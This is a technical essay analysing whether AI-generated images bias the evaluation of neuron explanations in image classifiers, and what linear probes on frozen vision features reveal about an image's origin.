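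Asking for a painting clearly made the images less like photographs. The other four prompts differed by at most 0.02 on this measure, which is small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.08. The close-up prompt produced the images closest to the ImageNet photographs, but they were also the least varied. A second generator, Stable Cascade, came no closer to the photographs, and its images were even more uniform, with similarities of 0.92 to 0.94 among themselves.

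A similarity of 0.72 is hard to judge without knowing how similar two photographs of the same thing are. In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) found that, for a different set of 41 concepts, photographs of the same concept had an average CLIP similarity of 0.74 to each other. Generated images had a similarity of 0.67 to 0.71 to the photographs, depending on the generator, and 0.86 to 0.91 to each other. So a generated image is almost as close to a photograph of the concept as another photograph is, but generated images of a concept vary much less than photographs do.

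### Overlap and equivalence

The two kinds of image may have different effects even though zero lies within one standard deviation of the average difference. The standard deviation describes how much the difference varies from class to class. The uncertainty of the average is its standard error, which with 50 classes is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{50}$, or about a seventh of it. If the average difference were half a standard deviation, zero would lie within one standard deviation of it, but the average would be about 3.5 standard errors from zero and the difference would almost certainly be real.

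The criterion is also easier to pass when the differences vary widely between units. Suppose generated images raised half the units by one standard deviation and lowered the other half by as much. The average difference would be zero and the spread wide, so the units would pass easily even though each had a large origin effect.

To show equivalence, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a difference they can tolerate, then show that the confidence interval for the difference lies within that tolerance. For a single unit, this takes more images than *CoSy* used. With 50 images of each kind and equal spreads, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 0.39 standard deviations either way. Reducing that to 0.2 would take about 190 images of each kind, but ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photographs per class.

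### Wrong descriptions as a baseline

Another experiment in the paper gives better evidence, although the team designed it for a different purpose. To check that *CoSy* gives bad descriptions low scores, they paired each output unit with the wrong class. For example, they might compare the mug unit's activations on generated submarines with its activations on ImageNet's validation photographs. Since the generated images don't show the unit's class, the AUC should be about 0.5. If output units generally responded more strongly to generated images, the AUC would be higher.

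It didn't. The average AUC for wrong descriptions was between 0.44 and 0.49 in the four models. In an appendix, Kopf and colleagues repeated the experiment after removing photographs of the unit's own class from the comparison set:

| Model | AUC, correct class | AUC, wrong class | MAD, correct class | MAD, wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.98 ± 0.09 | 0.52 ± 0.24 | 6.59 ± 2.14 | 0.08 ± 0.91 |
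| DenseNet161 | 0.99 ± 0.08 | 0.52 ± 0.24 | 7.33 ± 1.91 | 0.04 ± 0.84 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.99 ± 0.07 | 0.49 ± 0.24 | 8.01 ± 2.28 | −0.01 ± 0.81 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.99 ± 0.05 | 0.52 ± 0.22 | 14.7 ± 3.88 | 0.13 ± 1.11 |

The slightly higher AUCs for wrong classes are probably due to chance. A unit's own class makes up only 50 of the 50,000 validation photographs, so removing that class can change the AUC by at most about 0.001. The average AUC over 50 units, with a spread of 0.24, has a standard error of about 0.03, so a different random choice of wrong classes could easily move it by several hundredths.

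This second version isolates the average origin effect quite well. The comparison photographs include every other class in equal numbers, so over many random choices of wrong class, the differences in subject matter cancel and leave the average effect of using generated images, including any systematic difference in framing. If the MADs are in standard deviations, as in the standardised formula, that effect was between −0.01 and 0.13, with a standard error of 0.11 to 0.16. An average effect of half a standard deviation would be hard to reconcile with any of the four models' results.

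It also suggests why the class units responded slightly more to generated images of their own class. The generated mugs were probably particularly clear examples of mugs, since a general upward shift in activation would also have appeared for the wrong classes.

Individual units, however, varied widely in their scores for wrong classes, with a standard deviation of more than 0.2 for AUC and about 0.8 to 1.1 for MAD. Some of this spread must come from subject matter, since a generated submarine will excite the unit for another kind of vessel more than the unit for a kind of dog. Some could also come from the images being generated, if that raises the activation of some units and lowers that of others. Scoring photographs of the same wrong classes in the same way would show how much of the spread comes from subject matter.

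Averages also hide failures for correct descriptions. ResNet18's average of 0.98 and spread of 0.09 are about what we would get if 48 units scored 1 and two scored 0.5. A class name with two meanings, such as "crane", could produce a score near 0.5 if the generator drew the bird but the unit detected the machine.

### How an origin effect biases the score

Even a moderate origin effect can distort a *CoSy* score. We can work out by how much if the unit's activations follow a normal distribution, with the same spread for the generated images as for the comparison photographs. Let $d$ be the difference between the group means in standard deviations. If we draw one image from each group, the difference between their activations has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, because the variances of two independent draws add up. The generated image therefore has the higher activation with probability

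$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ has the same meaning as before. In a *CoSy* comparison, $d$ is the sum of the concept effect and the origin effect. The table gives the resulting AUCs, with both effects in standard deviations:

| Concept effect | Origin effect −0.5 | Origin effect 0 | Origin effect +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (wrong description) | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
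| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 1.5 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

An origin effect of +0.5 gives a completely wrong description a score of 0.64, the same score a weak but genuine description would get with no origin effect. An origin effect of −0.5 lowers the score of a good description with a concept effect of 1.5 from 0.86 to 0.76.

An origin effect can barely change the AUC when the concept effect is very strong. Correct class names had MADs of 6.6 or more, so an origin effect of half a standard deviation in either direction would have left their AUCs practically unchanged. In another of *CoSy*'s checks, Kopf and colleagues regenerated the images for six ResNet18 classes with ten different random seeds, and the average AUC for each class stayed between 0.992 and 1. The generator was evidently consistent, but AUCs this close to the maximum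 provide almost no evidence about origin effects. The bias would distort scores most for hidden units, whose descriptions often fit only moderately well.

If a unit's activation shifts by the same amount for every concept when images are generated rather than photographed, the shift doesn't change which of two descriptions of the unit scores higher. It does distort comparisons between units, layers or models whose shifts differ. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) avoids a constant shift by scoring generated images only against other generated images.

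The assumption of equal spread is doubtful because generated images of a concept are so alike. If activations on the generated images vary only half as much as those on the comparison photographs, the $\sqrt{2}$ in the formula becomes $\sqrt{1 + 0.25} \approx 1.12$. A description with a concept effect of 1.5 then scores 0.91 instead of 0.86, even though the average activation has not changed.

Many hidden units output exactly zero for a large share of images, which produces ties. As written, *CoSy*'s formula counts a pair only if the concept image scores strictly higher, so a tie counts as a loss. If a unit outputs zero on half the images of each kind, a quarter of all pairs are ties, and a wrong description scores 0.375 instead of 0.5. An upward origin effect could then raise the score to 0.5 and go unnoticed. Software that counts each tie as half a win avoids this problem.

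The score has weaknesses unrelated to generated images. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests measures by removing correct concept labels or adding wrong ones and checking whether the score falls as it should. Both AUC and MAD failed, and the paper concludes that neither can be relied on alone. Researchers continue to use both measures, and *LINE* still compares generated concept images with ordinary photographs.

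### From output units to hidden units

Output units are more likely than hidden units to respond to generated images as they do to photographs. Training rewards a mug unit for responding to mugs and ignoring everything else that varies among photographs, such as lighting, camera and compression. The training set contains no generated images, but a unit that ignores so much may well ignore a generator's traces too. Hidden units have no such target, so they may carry information that later layers discard. Classifiers trained on hidden activations can often detect whether an image is generated or real. Researchers mostly want descriptions for hidden units, since output units already have class names.

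No published study appears to have repeated *CoSy*'s same-class check on the hidden units of these models, but the paper's scores for hidden units are some evidence that generated images do not strongly excite most of them. One labelling method it evaluated often produced vague phrases such as "white areas" or even "nothing". In the second-to-last layer of four ImageNet models, that method's descriptions had average AUCs of 0.44, 0.53, 0.59 and 0.61. If generated images strongly excited most units in these layers, such vague descriptions should have scored well above 0.5 in all four models. The evidence is weak because some descriptions may have been partly right and others may have described things the unit responds to less than average.

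Sen Sarma and colleagues compared hidden units directly, on scenes matched by caption rather than by class. The overlap counts discussed earlier exaggerate the difference, but two of the study's other measures do not. The first is the number of the 64 hidden units whose average activation was lower on the altered or generated images than on the photographs. The second is the average fall in activation among units whose label, such as "bathtub" or "desk", matches an object in the photograph. The team ran the comparison on two scene classifiers, one trained on the SUN2012 photographs and the other on ADE20K.

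| Images compared with the photographs | Units with a lower average (of 64) | Average fall in units with a matching label |
|---|---|---|
| SUN2012: Stable Diffusion, prompt only | 42 | 0.74 |
| SUN2012: Stable Diffusion, prompt and photograph | 53 | 1.20 |
| SUN2012: photographs after JPEG compression | 12 | −0.07 |
| SUN2012: photographs after mild blur | 22 | 0.03 |
| SUN2012: photographs after medium blur | 37 | 0.19 |
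| ADE20K: Stable Diffusion, prompt only | 38 | 1.38 |
| ADE20K: Stable Diffusion, prompt and photograph | 37 | 0.41 |
| ADE20K: FLUX.1, prompt only | 34 | 1.05 |
| ADE20K: FLUX.1, prompt and photograph | 31 | 0.20 |

If generating an image had no systematic effect, about 32 of the 64 units would have a lower average. The counts for FLUX.1, a newer generator, were 31 and 34. The team still describes this result as significant suppression of activations, but these counts don't indicate a general downward shift. Stable Diffusion did lower most units on SUN2012. JPEG compression, however, lowered only 12, so it must have raised most of the others. Ordinary file handling can therefore produce a lopsided count, although the shifts from compression were probably small.

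The units with matching labels show a clearer effect. Their activation fell in every comparison with generated images, by much more than compression or mild blur could explain. The fall is large enough to matter, given that the labelled units in the SUN2012 classifier had average activations of roughly 1 to 6 for their own concept on photographs from the web. The measure excludes every pair in which either image gave an activation of zero, so it misses cases where a generated image did not activate the unit at all.

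But the responses may have fallen because the generator left objects out. The prompts listed everything annotated in the photograph, and generators often omit a few items from a long list or draw them small. A bathtub unit that responds weakly to a bathroom without a bathtub is working correctly. The FLUX.1 results support this explanation. The fall shrank from 1.05 to 0.20 when the same generator received the photograph as well as the prompt, and so could keep the photograph's objects and layout. The fall for Stable Diffusion also shrank on ADE20K but grew on SUN2012, perhaps because of the distortion mentioned earlier.

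Class units in *CoSy* responded slightly more to generated images than to real ones, while labelled hidden units in this study responded less. The prompts may be part of the reason, since generators can draw one object in close-up more accurately than a room with a dozen listed objects.

### Concept directions in hidden layers

Other researchers have compared whole layers by means of concept directions. A concept direction (or concept activation vector) points from a layer's average activations on unrelated images towards its average activations on images of the concept. In its simplest form,

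$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{gen}} = \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{gen}} - \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{neg}}, \qquad \mathbf{v}_{\text{photo}} = \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{photo}} - \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{neg}},$$

where each $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ lists the average activations of all units in the layer and "neg" marks the unrelated images. If generated images and photographs had the same average effect on every unit, the two directions would coincide and their cosine similarity would be 1.

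Astolfi and colleagues computed both directions for their 41 concepts in the last two convolutional layers or blocks of four ImageNet classifiers, using 200 generated images per concept from each generator. The average cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.59 for Stable Diffusion 3.5, and 0.54 for both FLUX and GPT-Image-1, an image generator built on a multimodal language model. They describe this as only partial alignment.

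The disagreement changes what people would conclude about a classifier. The team used the directions to estimate how much each concept contributes to a class. The importance of "spotted" for the dalmatian class was 0.171 with the direction from photographs, but between 0.018 and 0.032 with directions from generated images. A researcher using the generated images might have decided that the classifier hardly uses spots to recognise dalmatians.

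The images' origin, generated or photographed, is one possible cause of the low similarities. Both directions use the same unrelated images, so at least one direction mixes the concept with a difference of origin. But an origin effect shared by all concepts should lower every similarity, and some were high. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, the similarity was 0.89 for "cloister" and 0.28 for "cast iron". For "chequered", it was 0.22 with FLUX and 0.66 with Stable Diffusion 3.5. These large differences between concepts suggest that much of the gap comes from what the generators produced for each word. The photographs are also a particular selection, and a second collection of cast-iron photographs might not match the first perfectly.

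An earlier experiment tests this more directly. Campi, De Santis and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Synthetic Concept Activation Vectors via Generative Models*, compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version of the same generator that they had fine-tuned on a few photographs. They found that the generated directions were most faithful for simple concepts such as textures, and that fine-tuning often helped:

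| Concept | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Pen | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| Spotted | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Grass | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Fin | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Sphere | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Cloister | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Fine-tuning of this kind normally leaves the decoder unchanged, so pens generated after fine-tuning should carry the same decoder traces as those generated before it. Yet their direction agrees closely with that of the photographs, so the decoder can't have caused most of the original gap for pens. Most likely, the generator learned to draw the kind of pen in the photographs, though it may also have learned something of their grain and lighting. If the comparison included the few training photographs, the agreement will look better than it would on new photographs.

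A single unit can show a large origin effect even when agreement across the layer is good. When the generated and photographic directions have a cosine similarity of 0.93, the component of the generated direction perpendicular to the photographic one is about 0.4 times as long as the parallel component. The perpendicular component might be spread over hundreds of units or concentrated almost entirely in a handful.

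## What frozen vision features reveal about an image's origin

Researchers can use concept directions to compare generated images and photographs one concept at a time, or a linear probe to look for a difference that holds across all subjects. To build a probe, they run both kinds of image through a vision model, record the activations of one layer, and train a simple classifier on them to predict which images came from a generator. The vision model's features are called frozen because its own weights stay unchanged. Such probes often succeed, but their success doesn't show that the model's units respond abnormally to generated images.

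### What a linear probe can show

The probe gives each image the score

$$z = w_1a_1 + w_2a_2 + \dots + w_na_n + b,$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and training chooses the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$ so that generated images score higher. The gap between the average scores of the two groups is

$$\bar z_{\text{gen}} - \bar z_{\text{photo}} = \sum_i w_i\,\delta_i,$$

where $\delta_i$ is how much higher unit $i$'s average is on generated images than on photographs. If the average scores differ on new images, at least one $\delta_i$ isn't zero. So some unit responds to the images' origin, or to something else that differs between the two sets, such as subject or file format.

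But every $\delta_i$ may be tiny. Suppose a layer has 1,024 units whose activations vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and generating an image raises each activation by the same small amount $\delta$. A probe that simply adds up the activations gets a total shift of $1024\,\delta$, while the standard deviation of the sum is only $\sqrt{1024} = 32$. The two groups are then $32\,\delta$ standard deviations apart. With normal distributions, the formula used for *CoSy* scores gives these AUCs:

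| Shift per unit, in standard deviations | AUC of one unit | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.506 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 0.514 | 0.87 |
| 0.10 | 0.528 | 0.988 |
| 0.15 | 0.542 | 0.9997 |

With a shift of 0.10, the probe distinguishes generated images from photographs almost perfectly, yet any single unit's responses to the two kinds of image overlap almost completely. The shift would therefore not be a concern for someone testing that unit with generated mugs.

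Real units are correlated, which can make it harder or easier for a probe to tell generated images from photographs. Suppose two units respond almost identically, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 0.05. If the first unit's mean response is 0.1 higher for generated images and the second's is unchanged, a probe that subtracts one from the other separates the two groups by two standard deviations. Its AUC is 0.92, compared with 0.53 for the first unit alone.

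A probe's AUC of 0.92 could come from small shifts across many units or from one unit that shifts by two standard deviations while the rest don't move, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. Data from the 64-unit layer that Sen Sarma and colleagues recorded suggest that real shifts are uneven. Among the 53 units whose averages fell when Stable Diffusion was given both the photograph and a prompt, the drops ranged from 0.003 to 0.60.

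Learned feature directions are a special case because each one, like a probe, is a weighted combination of many neurons. A direction that points the same way as the probe separates the two kinds of image just as well, and a partly aligned direction still separates them to some extent. In the example with independent neurons, if the groups are two standard deviations apart along the best direction, they are half a standard deviation apart along a feature direction with a cosine similarity of 0.25 to it, which is enough to give a wrong description an AUC of 0.64.

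A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the difference. A classifier computes its score for "coffee mug" from the same features with its own weights, $u_i$, so generation changes the mug score by $\sum_i u_i\delta_i$. This sum can be zero even when $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$ is large. A probe might therefore be able to identify an image's origin from the last hidden layer even though the average origin effects for wrong classes in *CoSy* are near zero.

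### From GANs to diffusion models

Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) popularised this kind of probe in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*. They first tested a detector that other researchers had trained to distinguish photographs from images generated by one GAN, ProGAN. When tested on photographs and images from a latent diffusion model, it correctly classified 99.6 per cent of the photographs but only 3 per cent of the generated images. It had apparently learned to detect ProGAN's traces and classified any image without them as a photograph.

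Ojha and colleagues then used the frozen features of CLIP, which was not trained for this task. They tried a linear probe and an even simpler method that gives each image the label of its nearest neighbour in the training set. They evaluated both by average precision. To compute it, one ranks the images from highest to lowest score, finds at each generated image the share of images up to that point that are generated, and averages these shares. A perfect order gives 1. With equal numbers of each kind, a random order gives about 0.5 and a completely reversed one about 0.31.

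After training only on ProGAN images and photographs, the linear probe had a mean average precision of 0.95 on diffusion and autoregressive generators, compared with 0.91 for the nearest-neighbour method and 0.76 for the fully trained detector. The probe's accuracy, which depends on a fixed threshold, was less consistent. On images from one latent diffusion model, it fell from 94 to 74 per cent when the team turned on classifier-free guidance, a common setting that makes images follow the prompt more closely.

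They also plotted the features of four encoders in two dimensions. CLIP's features formed separate clusters for photographs and ProGAN images, but those of two networks trained on ImageNet did not. One of the two was a ViT-B/16, the same architecture as one of *CoSy*'s classifiers. But a two-dimensional plot mostly shows the largest differences between images, which in an ImageNet network are likely to be differences of subject. A probe could still find a smaller difference between photographs and ProGAN images in these networks' features.

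Ojha and colleagues' method performed worse on newer generators. In *DNA*, Dou, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured its average accuracy on them at 65.5 per cent. On FLUX images it was 52 per cent, about the same as guessing.

### SynthCLIC

In most of these comparisons, photographs and generated images may also differ in subject. Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026), in *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, reduced this problem with a caption-matched dataset, SynthCLIC. They took professional and mobile-phone photographs from an image-compression competition and used Gemini, a multimodal language model, to describe each one. Four generators (Imagen 3, FLUX dev, FLUX schnell and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium) then each made a new image from the description. The team tried to keep each photograph's aspect ratio, and put each photograph and its four counterparts together in either the training set or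 the test set. The test set had 428 photographs and 1,712 generated images.

Their probe used 1,024 features from the last layer of a CLIP encoder. They trained it on SynthCLIC and two other datasets, SynthBuster+ and CNNSpot. SynthBuster+ pairs older photographs, mostly of outdoor and street scenes, with images from latent diffusion models and from the same four generators. CNNSpot is the GAN-heavy benchmark that Ojha and colleagues had trained on. The table gives mean average precision.

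| Training set | Tested on SynthCLIC | Tested on SynthBuster+ | Tested on CNNSpot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthCLIC | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| SynthBuster+ | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| CNNSpot | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| All three | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The probe trained on SynthCLIC did well on new images from the same four generators, but its score fell to 0.42, below chance, on the GAN-heavy set. In one analysis on CNNSpot, its AUC was 0.094, meaning that in about nine out of ten pairs of a photograph and a generated image, the photograph got the higher "generated" score. CLIP's features still separated photographs from generated images, but in the opposite direction. A larger external test showed a similar pattern, with scores of 0.87 for latent diffusion models, 0.73 for commercial generators, 0.41 for the one pixel-space diffusion model and 0.36 for two GANs.

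A unit that contributes to the SynthCLIC probe may respond more strongly to generated images from FLUX and less strongly to those from a GAN. Any correction for a unit's origin effect would therefore have to be measured separately for each generator, not once for all of them.

The fall from 1.00 to 0.61 in the second row seems to me even more informative. SynthBuster+ includes images from all four SynthCLIC generators, so it was mainly the photographs and prompts that changed. Willi and colleagues describe many of the SynthBuster+ photographs as overly bright and of fairly low quality, so a probe could do very well on that dataset by recognising its photographs. Much of the apparent sensitivity to generated images may therefore be a response to this one collection of photographs.

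### Style or trace?

CLIP places text and images in one space, so Willi and colleagues used text descriptions to find out what the SynthCLIC probe responded to. They had ChatGPT propose pairs of opposite photographic descriptions, such as "sharp detail" and "blurry detail", and used 168 pairs. For each pair, they subtracted the second description's vector from the first's to get a direction, then scored images for that cue by their position along the direction.

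They then compared each generated image with its own photograph. For each cue, they divided the average change by the standard deviation of the changes:

| Cue | Paired change |
|---|---|
| Streaked background from panning the camera | +1.03 |
| Clean low-light rendering | +0.90 |
| Clean framing | +0.83 |
| Documentary look | −0.69 |
| Instant-film texture | −0.71 |

If the changes follow a normal distribution, a value of 1.03 means about 85 per cent of generated images scored higher than their photographs. The generated images tended to be cleaner, more carefully composed and more polished.

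Among images of the same origin, clean framing had the strongest correlation with higher probe scores, at 0.33, followed by clean low-light rendering at 0.31. Instant-film texture, a documentary look and legible text went with lower scores. A correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the score, so no single cue explains the probe. These correlations also don't show that the probe depends on any of the cues.

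Most of these cues reflect photographic style. A studio photographer can also produce clean framing and a noiseless night scene. A unit that responds more strongly to such images would presumably also respond more strongly to studio photographs than to snapshots, so it would be responding to generated images as it does to photographs. This still biases the comparison, but a researcher could reduce the bias by prompting for cluttered phone snapshots or by choosing more polished comparison photographs.

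Noise and texture are harder to classify. A night scene may look clean because the generator learned from good photographs, or because the last denoising steps removed too much fine variation, and either could produce the same cue score. The cue names can also mislead. I doubt that many of the generated images show a panning shot, so the first cue in the table may be detecting softly blurred backgrounds instead. A vocabulary of photographic terms would also mostly miss periodic decoder patterns, which have no everyday description.

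The named cues hold much of the information about an image's origin, but not all of it. A probe on all 1,024 features had an AUC of 0.921, compared with 0.893 for the features projected into the space that CLIP shares with text and 0.834 for the 168 cue scores alone. The remaining information could be traces of generation or aspects of style that the cues don't cover.

SynthCLIC images contain other usable evidence. A convolutional detector trained on them and designed to pick up low-level traces reached a mean average precision of 0.98, compared with 0.92 for the CLIP probe. CLIP's last layer seems either to lose some of this evidence or to hold it in a form that a linear probe can't use.

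Zhou and colleagues provide more direct evidence that decoder traces play little part in some probes. They trained linear probes on several recent encoders with fully generated images, then tested them on photographs that had only been passed through a diffusion model's autoencoder, which produces every pixel anew but keeps the photograph's content and style. The probes flagged between 0.4 and 17 per cent of these reconstructions as generated, depending on the encoder and the autoencoder. Another detector, trained on autoencoder output, flagged 68 to nearly 100 per cent of the same images, so the decoder had left detectable traces. A probe trained on reconstructions might find those traces in the frozen features too, but the probes trained on fully generated images hardly relied on them.

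For encoders like these, I think style and composition are the better first guess when a probe succeeds on images composed by a generator.

### Looking for the units responsible

Dou and colleagues tried to find the individual units behind a successful probe. For each of the 24 layers in a CLIP encoder, they averaged the activations over photographs and over generated images, then measured the cosine distance between the two averages. The distance was close to zero in the early layers and rose sharply from about layer 8. Probes were also more accurate with later layers than with the first six. For images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, accuracy was 62.1 per cent with layers 1 to 6, 90.7 per cent with layers 7 to 11, 98.4 per cent with layers 12 to 18 and 86.2 per cent with the remaining layers.

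This seems to conflict with the idea that early units are most exposed to differences in the power spectrum, but the team measured only the class token, a set of activations that summarises the image in a vision transformer. The token starts out the same for every image and gathers information from the image patches layer by layer. In the first few layers, the average class tokens for dogs and for cars would also be similar. The activations at the patches could differ much earlier, and the distance between class tokens wouldn't show it.

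To choose units within the middle layers, Dou and colleagues gave each unit $k$ the score

$$S_k = |\,\bar g_k \cdot \bar a_k \cdot w_k\,|.$$

Here $\bar a_k$ is the unit's mean activation, $w_k$ is its weight in the trained probe, and $\bar g_k$ is the average size of the gradient, which measures how much a small change in the activation changes the probe's error. They sorted the units by score and kept those before the sharpest bend in the curve of sorted scores.

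The three parts are less independent than they appear. If the gradient comes from the same linear probe, calculus gives it as $(p - y)\,w_k$, where $p$ is the probability that the probe assigns to "generated" and $y$ is 1 for a generated image and 0 for a photograph. Averaging its size over images gives

$$S_k = C\, w_k^2\, |\bar a_k|,$$

where $C$ is the same for every unit in the layer. The score therefore counts the probe's weight twice and never directly compares the unit's activations on the two kinds of image.

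The method finds units that contribute heavily to the probe's output on average, which need not be the units whose activations differ most between photographs and generated images. Suppose two units have equal weights and are scored on equal numbers of photographs and generated images. One averages 5.0 on photographs and 5.1 on generated images, and it gets a high score because both averages are large. The other averages −0.5 on photographs and +0.5 on generated images. Its shift is ten times as large, but its score is zero because its overall mean activation is zero.

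### Were the units dormant?

Dou and colleagues describe the selected units as dormant during ordinary tasks, and say their method awakens the units' latent ability to recognise generated images. This claim would need evidence that the units are inactive on ordinary photographs, or at least that the encoder can do its ordinary work without them. Selecting units with a trained probe provides neither, and because the selection score favours units with large mean activations, it should, if anything, exclude quiet ones.

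One of the paper's experiments tested whether the selected units matter for detection by comparing them with units chosen at random from outside the selection. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, accuracy was 98.4 per cent with the selected units and 89.25 per cent with the random ones. The random units' high accuracy contradicts the paper's conclusion that the knowledge is confined to a sparse set of specialised units. It fits better with a difference between generated images and photographs that is spread widely over the layer.

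In another experiment, the team set the selected units to zero and left the detector otherwise unchanged:

| Units set to zero | Accuracy | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 97.9% |
| Random units | 91.1% | 97.1% |
| Random units with similar activations | 92.0% | 97.7% |
| Selected units | 65.1% | 90.6% |

Accuracy fell much more than average precision, which depends only on the order of the scores. Zeroing a unit removes its average contribution, $w_k\bar a_k$, from every image's score, and the selection rule picks units for which this contribution is large. Suppose the selected units together add 3 to the score of every image. Without them, all scores fall by 3 and many generated images drop below the threshold, even if they still rank above the photographs. The control uses units with similar activations but doesn't match their weights, so it doesn't rule out this shift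 as the cause. Setting each unit to its average activation instead of zero would have avoided the problem.

Some loss of average precision remains, so the selected units carry information about an image's origin. But calling them "dormant" implies that they are inactive the rest of the time, which these experiments didn't measure.

### Comparing activations within one image

A more direct way to find origin-sensitive units is to put photographed and generated pixels in the same picture. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissect and Prune*, had Stable Diffusion 1.5 repaint a randomly placed rectangle in each photograph and kept the original pixels everywhere else. They then measured, for each convolutional channel,

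$$S_k = \mu_{\text{in}}^{(k)} - \mu_{\text{out}}^{(k)},$$

the channel's average activation inside the rectangle minus its average outside. Over about 6,400 images, accidental differences in what the rectangles show should largely cancel. Camera, lighting and file format are also the same for both regions at the outset, which is hard to achieve with separate images.

Some channels responded mainly inside the rectangle and others mainly outside it, while many showed no clear difference. However, these were the 2,048 channels in the last convolutional layer of two detectors trained to distinguish generated images from photographs, and that training favored channels that respond to origin. We can't infer from this result how many such channels an ordinary image classifier has, though the same measurement would work there.

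The team then compressed images with WebP and measured how much each channel's activation changed. The channels with the strongest preference for either generated or photographed regions changed the most. Kim and colleagues conclude that these channels rely on fragile cues such as compression artefacts.

That may be right, but differences in activation size between channels could produce some of the same pattern. The team measured both quantities in raw activation units. If one channel's activations are ten times as large as another's but otherwise identical, its inside-outside difference is ten times as large and its mean squared change under compression is a hundred times as large. Dividing each channel's activations by their standard deviation before computing the two quantities would show how much of the relationship remains.

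When the team removed the channels at both extremes and retrained only the final layer, the two detectors still had average AUCs of at least 0.999 on unprocessed images from nine generators. The retraining also included the repainted images, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of removing channels. Still, as in Dou and colleagues' experiment, units other than the strongest also carried information about an image's origin.

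### Stability under small edits

A unit may have the same average activation on photographs and diffusion-generated images but respond less steadily to one of them. MBZUAI's *New synthetic-image detector focuses on what makes real images real* (2025) describes ConV, a method that tests this for whole feature vectors. Mingming Gong of MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, developed it with colleagues there and elsewhere. They alter an image slightly, for example by changing its brightness, rotating it or blurring it. They then run the original and altered versions through DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels, and measure how far the features move.

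After a small edit, the features of generated images moved further than those of photographs. This distance alone, with no training on generated images, separated the two with an average AUC of 0.871 on an ImageNet benchmark. The proposed explanation is that photographs occupy a thin curved surface within the space of possible features. A small edit moves a photograph along this surface but moves a generated image further away from it. Put more simply, DINOv2 learned to give similar features to differently cropped and recoloured versions of the same picture, and it may do this best for pictures like those it learned from.

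If individual units behave in the same way, two generated mugs that differ slightly in brightness could produce activations that differ more than those from two photographed mugs. A test would then need more generated images for the same precision. But the measure covers the whole feature vector, so the instability might be confined to a few units. Sharpness could also contribute, since blurring changes a crisp image more than a soft one.

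The difference in stability also varies between generators. Kim and colleagues tested WaRPAD, another detector based on feature stability, and found an average AUC of 0.755 over nine generators. The AUC was 0.962 for aMUSEd but only 0.561 for FLUX. The average fell to 0.631 after compression, resizing and colour changes. For some recent generators, the difference in stability may be small.

### What the encoder saw in pretraining

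All these results depend on the encoder's training images. If a recent encoder's training data includes many generated images from the web, often with captions that identify them as generated, a generated image may be no more out of distribution for it than a watercolour.

Besides counting web addresses, Zhou and colleagues looked for signs of this exposure in the encoders. For encoders that connect images with text, they checked which words from a list best matched collections of generated images. The list included words about authenticity, words about subjects and the names of generators. They also trained a linear probe on each encoder with images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows both results for Chameleon, a collection of generated images and photographs gathered online. The first row uses Ojha and colleagues' probe.

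| Encoder | Best-matching text for generated images | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (2021) | "modern design" | 60% |
| SigLIP (2023) | "unaltered" | 61% |
| MetaCLIP (2023) | "AI generated" | 64% |
| SigLIP 2 (2025) | "genuine" | 86% |
| MetaCLIP 2 (2025) | "AI generated" | 93% |
| Perception Encoder (2025) | "AI generated" | 96% |

The text matches are good evidence of exposure. Zhou and colleagues also collected 3,000 images from a Midjourney forum in late 2025, after the release of all these encoders. MetaCLIP, MetaCLIP 2 and Perception Encoder matched them best with a label naming Midjourney. These three encoders couldn't have memorised the images, so they must have learned what Midjourney images tend to look like.

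It is less clear that exposure explains the probes' accuracy. MetaCLIP already associated such images with "AI generated", yet its probe did little better than CLIP's. SigLIP 2 did not make the association, probably because its training data date from 2022, as Zhou and colleagues point out. Its probe still reached 86 per cent. Newer encoders have also improved in other ways, some of which must help.

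For encoders trained without text, Zhou and colleagues compared two copies of DINOv3, one trained on web images and the other on satellite images. Probes on the web-trained copy detected 89.5 per cent of Chameleon's generated images, while those on the satellite-trained copy detected only 12.1 per cent. They attribute the difference to generated images in the web data. But the satellite-trained copy had not been trained on ordinary photographs of people, rooms or mugs either, so its low score may reflect poor features for such scenes. A fair test would compare two copies trained on the same web images, with the generated images removed from one copy's training set. The team considered retraining at that scale infeasible.

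A network's features can separate generated images from photographs even if it was never trained on generated images. Dou and colleagues applied their method to a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet and reached an average precision of 95.4 per cent. This suggests that the lack of clusters in Ojha and colleagues' plots was a limit of the plots. Some of the success may come from file format, since Dou and colleagues' data included GenImage, in which the photographs are JPEGs and the generated images are uncompressed. The result is still a reason not to assume that the hidden layers of *CoSy*'s classifiers contain no information about origin.

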